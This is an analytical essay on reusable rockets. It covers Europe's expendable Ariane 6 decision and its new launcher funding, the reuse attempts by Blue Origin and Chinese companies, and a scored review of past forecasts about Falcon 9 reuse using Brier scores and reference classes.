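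If Europe held back from reuse because the technology did not exist, the first re-flight in 2017 removed that obstacle, but if the reason was too few launches, no number of Falcon 9 flights could show that Europe was wrong. Tolker-Nielsen told SpaceNews that the low number of launches was "exactly" why Europe had chosen an expendable rocket, which fits what Israël said in 2016 better than what he said in 2023.

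Aschbacher, who now runs ESA, has not called the choice an error either, but he has changed what the agency buys. In SpaceDaily's *Europe needs reusable rockets to catch Musk's SpaceX* (2025), he described a "paradigm shift" in which private companies will develop the next rockets and ESA will pay for launches, as NASA does. A month later, in November 2025, ESA's member states met in Bremen to decide how much to give this plan, the European Launcher Challenge. ESA officials had expected about €400 million, according to The Space Review, but the states committed more than €900 million, according to European Spaceflight's *Over €900 Million Committed to European Launcher Challenge*.

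At the same meeting, ESA asked for €304.4 million to adapt Ariane 6 and got €145.9 million. The agency has since dropped a more powerful version of the rocket, saying there was "no programme need or justification" for it. ESA did not attribute the decision to the funding shortfall, but European Spaceflight's *ESA Confirms Ariane 6 Block 3 Upgrades Have Been Shelved* noted that member states had also declined to fund the new upper stage at that meeting.

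These votes are the best sign that European governments changed their minds, though they supported new companies as much as reuse. The Launcher Challenge pays for launches as well as for better rockets, and a company can win a contract without having landed a rocket. In August 2026 ESA signed the first three contracts, worth €543.6 million, with Isar Aerospace and Rocket Factory Augsburg of Germany and PLD Space of Spain. MaiaSpace was still waiting for its contract, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*. Stella Guillen, Isar's chief commercial officer, had told a conference that "Europe is behind, for sure," The Space Review reported.

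### American rivals

United Launch Alliance stayed closest to its original view. Its break-even analysis had favoured recovering only Vulcan's engines. That plan also suited a company with few launches, because building new tanks for every rocket would keep most of its factory busy. In November 2022 NASA and ULA brought back from orbit an inflatable heat shield of the kind the engines would need. But ULA discarded the engines on Vulcan's first flight, in January 2024, which suggests it did not see even this cheaper form of reuse as urgent.

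Blue Origin had no doubts about reuse. It designed New Glenn around a reusable booster, and reuse is vital to the rocket's business case because the booster is so large and expensive, according to The Space Review's *The great launch constraint*. The company lost the booster on New Glenn's first flight, in January 2025, and landed one on a ship on the second, that November.

On 19 April 2026 it launched the same booster again. The booster landed on a ship for the second time, but the upper stage left its payload, a communications satellite called BlueBird 7, in too low an orbit. One of the upper stage's engines had produced too little thrust, Fortune (2026) reported, and US regulators grounded the rocket until the investigation was complete. The satellite and the upper stage had fallen back into the atmosphere by the next day, according to DW. In Falcon 9's three total losses, the fault was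 also in the upper stage, which is new on every flight of either rocket.

The re-flight tested less than it appeared to. Blue Origin had replaced all seven of the booster's engines and kept the used ones for later flights, according to National Space Society's *New Glenn 3 Is a Step Toward Reusability with an Incomplete Mission*. SpaceX had kept all nine engines when it re-flew its first booster in 2017. Blue Origin re-flew its booster after five months, compared with almost a year for SpaceX, but it was faster partly because it did not refurbish the engines for that flight, which sceptics had expected to be the hard part. The flight showed that New Glenn's tanks and structure can survive a landing and fly again, but it gave little evidence of what Smith's target of 25 flights per booster will cost.

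### China, Russia and Japan

China made its first attempts to land the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2025, ten years after SpaceX's first success. The table lists four Chinese attempts alongside New Glenn's first three.

| Date | Rocket | Result for the booster |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | New Glenn | lost during descent |
| November 2025 | New Glenn | landed on a ship |
| December 2025 | Zhuque-3 | crashed near the landing pad |
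| December 2025 | Long March 12A | lost |
| April 2026 | New Glenn | landed on a ship, second flight |
| July 2026 | Long March 10B | recovered in a net at sea |
| August 2026 | Zhuque-3 | landed on a pad |

Zhuque-3, a rocket from the private Beijing company LandSpace, resembles Falcon 9 in its general design. Its booster has nine engines, separates a little over two minutes after liftoff, brakes with its engines on the way down and lands on unfolding legs. Unlike Falcon 9, it burns methane and has a body made largely of stainless steel. In August 2026 the booster landed in Gansu province while the upper stage put a satellite into orbit, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026).

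The Long March rockets are state-built. Catching a booster in a net at sea moves some of the landing equipment to the ship, so the booster does not need legs. Global Times' *Zhuque-3 Y2 landmark recovery test marks China's dual-track reusable rocket development* (2026) presents net recovery and landing on legs as parallel tracks. Paying for both means China does not depend on one design, but engineers have fewer flights of each to learn from.

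New Glenn and Zhuque-3 each landed on their second attempt. SpaceX had needed years of ocean tests and crashes before its first booster landing, but its rivals already knew that the method worked. The economic argument remains unsettled, because a single landing doesn't show how much it costs to fly a booster ten times. The Chinese programmes do have a likely source of launches in the country's own low-orbit constellations, which experts quoted by Xinhua expected Zhuque-3 to help deploy faster. China is therefore building reusable rockets under the conditions in which Webb thought they could make economic sense.

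Russia announced plans for a reusable rocket but has made little progress. In October 2020 its space agency, Roscosmos, ordered a preliminary design for Amur, a methane rocket with a reusable booster, and aimed to fly it in 2026. It later postponed the first flight to about 2030. Japan introduced an expendable rocket, the H3, in 2023, and its space agency is studying reuse through Callisto.

### Those who still doubt that reuse would pay for them

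A few weeks before Ariane 6 first flew, Tolker-Nielsen gave the fullest recent defence of making it expendable. "Our launch needs are so low that it wouldn't make sense economically," he said. He expected nine launches a year in 2028 and 2029. He said Europe would still need reuse once it launched often, and also to avoid wasting hardware, which is why ESA was paying for Themis.

A rough calculation shows how much his argument depends on the cost of developing reuse. If an Ariane launch costs €90 million, near the middle of Charmeau's target prices, and reuse saves 30 per cent, as Astorg expected, each launch saves €27 million. The table shows how many years it would take to recover the development cost, ignoring interest. The lower development cost is close to Musk's minimum for what SpaceX spent on reuse, and the higher one is what Europe spent on Ariane 6.

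| Launches a year | Years to recover €1 billion | Years to recover €4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 35 | 1 | 4 |

At nine launches a year, reuse looks reasonable if it adds €1 billion to the cost of a rocket that Europe is building anyway. It looks poor if Europe has to develop a whole new rocket, because recovering the cost would take 16 years, longer than the "more than ten" that Israël expected Ariane 6 to fly. In 2014 Europe was still choosing a design and might have paid only the extra €1 billion, if it had been able to master the technology. By 2024 it had spent the €4 billion on Ariane 6. Tolker-Nielsen's case was therefore stronger than it would have been in 2014, partly because Europe had already carried out the decision he was defending.

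Lionel Suchet, the interim head of CNES, said in 2025 that no major technological obstacles to reuse remained and that Europe would have a recoverable flight by 2030. But he still made the factory argument, pointing out that industry had sized its production for about a dozen Ariane 6 rockets a year and that reuse would automatically reduce the number it built. This would affect the whole "economic and industrial model", he told Polytechnique Insights, in *Ariane 6*. He did not expect demand to rise enough to make up the difference, since Europe planned to launch no more than a few hundred satellites in the coming years, mostly for its own secure communications network, IRIS².

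Some analysts hold that reuse pays only for a company with its own constellation, and that Europe would be copying only half of SpaceX's business. Starlink's large share of Falcon launches is good evidence for this view. But a rocket company can also launch someone else's constellation. Of the 30 Ariane 6 launches Arianespace had sold by June 2024, 18 were for Amazon's Kuiper network. Such a customer can leave, though, and once its network is complete, it needs launches only for replacement satellites.

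From 2017 to 2019, SpaceX re-flew boosters almost entirely for paying customers, because it had hardly begun to launch Starlink. On Webb's method, customer launches alone would have given it a return of about 8 per cent on its spending by 2021, so the claim that reuse pays only with a constellation is too strong. But that return is less than half of what Webb's investors usually required, and SpaceX launched more often for customers than Europe expects to. It would be reasonable for a company without a constellation to decline to invest, or for a government that requires a lower return to go ahead.

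### Doubts about Starship

Some of the doubt about reuse now concerns Starship, on which SpaceX means to reuse the upper stage as well as the booster. Refurbishment is again the main technical uncertainty, and it is harder this time because the upper stage's heat shield has to survive repeated returns from orbit without the long repairs that the Shuttle needed. In 2024, Tolker-Nielsen said he did not think Starship would be "a game-changer or a real competitor", because it was designed to take people to the Moon and Mars, while Ariane 6 was the right size for a satellite of four or five tonnes. His argument holds only if a Starship launch costs more than an Ariane 6 launch, or if satellite owners cannot share one. If SpaceX can refurbish both stages for a few million dollars, Starship could fly mostly empty and still cost less than Ariane 6.

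## How the forecasts on both sides score

The forecasts about Falcon 9 are old enough to check, unlike most of those about Starship. Of 35 dated forecasts made between 1999 and 2020, six came true, 14 failed, and 15 were too vague, conditional or open-ended to score. Sceptical and favourable forecasts failed about equally often, but in different ways.

### The scoring rules

A forecast counts only if it has a date, a named person or organisation behind it, and a claim about Falcon 9, reuse in general or the launch market. This rule excludes the anonymous engineer's prediction, in Halliwell's story, that a booster would come back wrecked. It also excludes a company's decisions about its own rockets, such as Roussel's refusal to reuse part of Ariane 6.

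The score depends on the forecaster's wording. If a forecast had a deadline, the event had to happen by then, and a near miss counts as a failure. Plans and hopes with a date are scored too, because the forecaster chose the date. Claims that something "might" happen are not scored, nor are claims that depend on a condition nobody met. A forecast with no end date is wrong if what it ruled out has happened, right if what it predicted has happened, and otherwise still open.

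"Sceptical" and "favourable" describe the claim, not the speaker. Shotwell's expectation that no booster would need more than ten flights counts as sceptical, although she was SpaceX's president. The odds SpaceX gave for individual landings need a different scoring method and are not in the table.

| Date | Forecaster | Kind | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1999 | Book | sceptical | Reusable rockets are cheaper in "no scenario" | failed |
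| Feb 2012 | Musk | favourable | Costs fall a hundredfold at a very high launch rate, by half at a low one | unscored: conditional |
| Mar 2013 | SpaceX | sceptical | Several ocean tests will fail | came true |
| Jun 2013 | Bowles, Arianespace | sceptical | Reuse is "a dream" | failed |
| Jan 2014 | SpaceX | favourable | A launch might cost $5–7 million | unscored: "might" |
| Feb 2014 | Brost, SpaceX | favourable | 15 launches in 2015 | failed: 7 |
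| Mar 2014 | Matsumori, SpaceX | favourable | Ten launches in 2014 | failed: 6 |
| Mar 2014 | Matsumori | favourable | Lower prices will bring more launches | unscored: prices hardly fell |
| Mar 2014 | Slack, ILS | sceptical | A flat market of 20–25 large satellites a year | failed: about 17 by 2018 |
| Mar 2014 | Slack | sceptical | No rival will look at reuse for ten years | failed by 2015 |
| Mar 2014 | Shotwell | favourable | A booster returns to the launch site in 2014 | failed: December 2015 |
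| Mar 2014 | Shotwell | favourable | First re-flight in 2015 | failed: March 2017 |
| Mar 2014 | Shotwell | favourable | SpaceX will solve the problem of reuse | came true |
| Oct 2014 | Musk | favourable | 80–90% chance that one of the coming flights lands and re-flies | unscored: no end date |
| Before Dec 2015 | Israël, Arianespace | favourable | SpaceX will recover a booster | came true |
| 2015 | Ragab and colleagues, ULA | sceptical | Landing boosters at sea takes ten flights to break even | unscored: conditional |
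| Dec 2015 | Le Gall, CNES | sceptical | A real reusable launcher "only works once or twice" | failed: 37 flights |
| Dec 2015 | Hale | sceptical | Reuse could save a lot or nothing | unscored: vague |
| Dec 2015 | SpaceX | favourable | First re-flight in 2016 | failed: March 2017 |
| Jan 2016 | Israël | sceptical | Europe has too few launches for reuse to pay | came true, by his own threshold |
| Early 2016 | The Space Review | sceptical | SpaceX will keep the savings until a rival matches its costs | came true |
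| Mar 2016 | Shotwell | favourable | A launch on a used booster for about $40 million | failed as a lasting price |
| Apr 2016 | Israël | sceptical | Reuse needs 35–40 launches a year for its full benefit | unscored: conditional |
| Apr 2016 | Jefferies | favourable | Prices 21–40% lower if customers get at least half the saving | unscored: conditional |
| Oct 2016 | Webb | sceptical | A new reusable system needs 15 to over 100 flights a year | unscored: conditional |
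| Mar 2017 | Halliwell, SES | favourable | Within 24 months customers will not care if a booster is new | unscored: true of companies, not governments |
| Mar 2017 | Musk | favourable | Re-flight within 24 hours by the end of 2018 | failed: nine days at best |
| Mar 2017 | Musk | favourable | A hundredfold cost cut is possible | unscored: no end date |
| Apr 2017 | Musk | favourable | All major parts reusable by 2018 | failed |
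| Apr 2017 | The Space Review | sceptical | The 24-hour re-flight might take more than a year | unscored: "might" |
| May 2018 | SpaceX | favourable | Block 5 boosters can make ten flights | came true |
| May 2018 | Astorg, CNES | sceptical | The new constellations might fail | unscored: "might" |
| Mar 2020 | Shotwell | sceptical | No booster will need more than ten flights | failed: 37 |
| Aug 2020 | Musk | favourable | A booster could make 100 flights or more | unscored: no end date |
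| Aug 2020 | Musk | favourable | Reuse breaks even at two flights and is ahead at three | unscored: costs unpublished |

Of the scored forecasts, three of the nine sceptical ones and three of the 11 favourable ones came true. Five of the eight favourable forecasts that failed were about events that happened later than forecast. SpaceX passed both of its launch targets in 2017, and it returned a booster to the launch site and re-flew one after the dates it had given. The $40 million price, the 24-hour re-flight and the reuse of all major parts have still not happened. Most of the sceptical forecasts that failed could not come true late, because Book, Bowles, Le Gall and Shotwell had ruled out things that then happened.

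Different rules would change some of these scores. SpaceX's forecast of a $5–7 million launch would count as a failure if the company hadn't said "might", and The Space Review gets no credit for correctly doubting the 24-hour re-flight. The rule for forecasts without an end date also favours proponents, because these forecasts can be settled only if the event happens, which proves proponents right and sceptics wrong.

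Musk's forecast of a hundredfold cost cut remains open for that reason, and its baseline has changed. In 2011 he measured the cut from the cost of a Falcon 9. In its *S-1/A*, an amended version of its 2026 prospectus, SpaceX aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99 per cent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. A hundredfold cut from the $2,700 per kilogram that SpaceX gives for the first Falcon 9 would require $27, so the new target is easier to meet, at about seven times that cost. The target depends on Starship, which first flew to orbit on 28 September 2026 and splashed down north of Hawaii three hours later, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026).

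### Which doubts people remember

SpaceX's prospectus describes the 2015 landing as something "many deemed impossible" but names none of the doubters. Within about a week of the first re-flight, Halliwell and Shotwell told stories about people who had called reuse impossible. People who prove a doubt wrong have a good story to tell, but a correct doubt is rarely repeated because the project it concerned is gone.

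Israël, one of the best-known sceptics, correctly expected SpaceX to land a booster. According to Behind the Black's *Arianespace admits it is in a head to head competition with SpaceX*, he said before SpaceX had recovered one that Arianespace fully expected it to succeed. He was unsure what refurbishment would cost compared with building a new stage on an existing production line. He also questioned whether operators would immediately put $200 million satellites on a used booster.

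Opinions gathered before the result was known give a fairer test. In 2016, before the first re-flight, Webb printed four statements to show how opinions differed. The two sceptical ones came from Book, who was wrong, and Israël, who was right about Europe. The two favourable ones were both conditional. Musk said in 2013 that reusing rockets like aeroplanes could cut costs by as much as a hundredfold, and Bezos said that commercial space exploration could advance as fast as internet commerce only if reusable rockets cut the cost. Four statements are far too few to settle anything, but the sceptics look much better in this sample than they would in a collection of famous mistakes.

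Nobody seems to have published a study that collected expert forecasts about reuse or launch costs in advance and then scored them. The 35 forecasts in the table are not a random sample. Journalists printed most of them because the speaker had an important job or had said something bold, so a cautious engineer who privately put the odds at 40 per cent would be missing from the table.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2012

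Looking at every similar project, including the forgotten ones, can correct for selective memory. Forecasters call this set of past cases a reference class. They use its success rate as a first estimate, then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case.

For reusable rockets, an obvious class is the American government's earlier programmes. Webb lists what they cost, in the dollars of the time.

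| Programme | What it was | Cost | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Aerospace Plane | a plane meant to fly to orbit in one stage | $3–5 billion | ended without flying |
| DC-X | a small test rocket that landed upright | $50 million | flew, but ended after the loss of the vehicle |
| X-33 | a test vehicle for VentureStar | $1 billion | ended before flight, after a ground-test failure |
| X-34 | a small winged test vehicle | $219 million | ended before any powered flight |

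Together the four programmes cost between $4.3 billion and $6.3 billion. A sceptic who predicted that none would lead to a working orbital rocket would have been right about all four. Only DC-X ever flew, so a prediction that none would fly would have been wrong once.

Suppose that a forecaster in 2012 wanted the probability that SpaceX would make launches cheaper through reuse. Adding the Space Shuttle to the four programmes gives five cases and no successes. A probability of zero would be too confident after only five cases, so the forecaster might use Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for small samples. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance of success next time at

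(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes in five cases, that is one in seven, or 14 per cent.

Another forecaster might have chosen SpaceX's own record as the reference class. By the end of 2012 the company had put a privately developed liquid-fuelled rocket into orbit and sent a spacecraft to the space station. Two successes in two cases give 75 per cent. But both successes come from SpaceX's list of its achievements, which has the same selection problem as the list of mistaken sceptics. Adding its failure to recover Falcon 9 boosters by parachute in 2010 lowers the estimate to 60 per cent.

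The choice of reference class therefore matters far more than the arithmetic. A broad class includes projects very unlike Falcon 9, such as a plane meant to reach orbit in one stage, while a narrow one has too few cases to give a reliable rate. The right class also depends on the question. DC-X had landed on its engines, so it is an encouraging precedent for whether a rocket could do that, but it is a discouraging one for whether reuse would pay.

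The record of the government programmes also reflects how their sponsors responded to setbacks. Webb points out that DC-X and X-33 each ended after a single failure, whereas SpaceX was still trying after five failed landings. If SpaceX had followed the sponsors' practice, it would have stopped in January 2015. A forecaster in 2012 could have raised the 14 per cent because SpaceX was less likely to stop after a failure, since Musk controlled the company and had said openly that the landings could fail.

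### How a Brier score treats boldness

Counting forecasts as right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

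In this invented example, a sceptic gives each of six SpaceX goals a 10 per cent chance, and a proponent gives each 90 per cent. SpaceX reached three of the goals: landing a booster, re-flying one, and flying one ten times. It missed the other three: a 24-hour re-flight by the end of 2018, the reuse of all major parts by 2018, and a lasting price of $40 million.

| Goals scored | Sceptic (10%) | Proponent (90%) | Always 50% |
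|---|---|---|---|
| The three SpaceX reached | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| The three it missed | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| All six | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The proponent looks far more accurate than the sceptic on the goals that people remember. Over all six goals they tie, and both do worse than someone who knows nothing and always answers 50 per cent. Which of them scores better therefore depends on which goals are counted. If a share h of the goals come true, the sceptic scores 0.01 + 0.8h and the proponent 0.81 − 0.8h. The sceptic beats the 50 per cent answer only if fewer than 30 per cent of the goals come true, and the proponent only if more than 70 per cent do.

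A forecaster who gave each of the three technical goals an 80 per cent chance and each of the date and price targets a 20 per cent chance would have scored 0.04 on each of the six. Forecasters could have drawn this distinction at the time, because by 2017 SpaceX had missed several of its own dates but later done what it had promised.

SpaceX did give numerical odds for landings. Musk put the first drone-ship attempt at 50 per cent, but the day before the planned launch he said he had "no idea" whether it would work (Sheridan, 2015, *SpaceX to try ocean platform landing of Falcon rocket*). "I pretty much made that up," he wrote of the figure, in answers that SpaceNews published. The figure was reasonable for someone who didn't know what to expect, since a 50 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether the landing succeeds or fails.

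SpaceX's numerical odds from 2013 to 2017 cover 24 attempts, if Musk's 70 per cent applies to the rest of 2016 and his hoped-for 90 per cent to 2017. Their Brier score is about 0.09, where lower is better. Without the 14 successes of 2017 it is 0.19, only modestly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 per cent. No sceptic seems to have published odds for the same landings, so the two sides' scores can't be compared.

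### Shared premises and commercial interests

Several of the 14 failed forecasts in the table share a cause, which is that SpaceX gave up on recovering the upper stage. The $5–7 million launch, the reuse of all major parts by 2018 and, for Falcon 9 at least, the hundredfold cost cut all depended on recovering it.

Suppose that each of three forecasts has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 2.7 per cent of the time, and a forecaster who manages it is probably bad at forecasting. If they rest entirely on one premise, all three will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the triple failure is no worse a sign than a single one. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the number of independent forecasts that n related ones are worth as

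n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half.

Correct forecasts also count for less when they rest on the same argument or evidence. Israël, Charmeau and Tolker-Nielsen all argued that Europe launches too rarely for reuse. Demand has so far supported them, but together they count as one good judgement about the European market. Dumbacher, Hale and Le Gall all worried about the work a returned rocket would need, and the Shuttle was the only orbital vehicle they could learn from.

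A sound premise can also lead to a bad forecast. The Space Review suggested that launch executives in 2014 had little interest in reuse partly because they expected the market to stay flat. The market was even weaker than Slack had forecast, yet engineers in Europe began work on a reusable engine within two years.

SpaceX and its rivals, which all had a commercial interest, made 26 of the 35 forecasts. SpaceX made all eight of the favourable forecasts that failed. An early date for cheap launches helps a company attract customers and investors, while a rival selling expendable rockets gains if customers think reuse is far off. Modest odds for a single test also suited SpaceX, because after forecasting a 10 per cent chance of success it could crash a booster without embarrassment. These interests may help explain why its odds for landings were much more cautious than its dates.

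Some errors, however, did not serve the speaker's interests. In Advanced Television's *SpaceX ‘discount’ welcomed by market*, Shotwell hoped that customers would "get comfortable flying the third or fourth time". A South Korean satellite has since flown on a booster's 33rd flight. A forecast that goes against the speaker's interests also deserves more weight than one that serves them. Israël told his customers to expect SpaceX to recover a booster, even though it would have served his interests to say it never would.

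Six of the nine forecasts from outside the launch companies are unscored because they are hedged, conditional or vague. They can still be useful. Webb made an exception in 2016 for a company with its own satellite constellation, so readers knew which development would overturn his general conclusion, although he gave them no date or probability to check.
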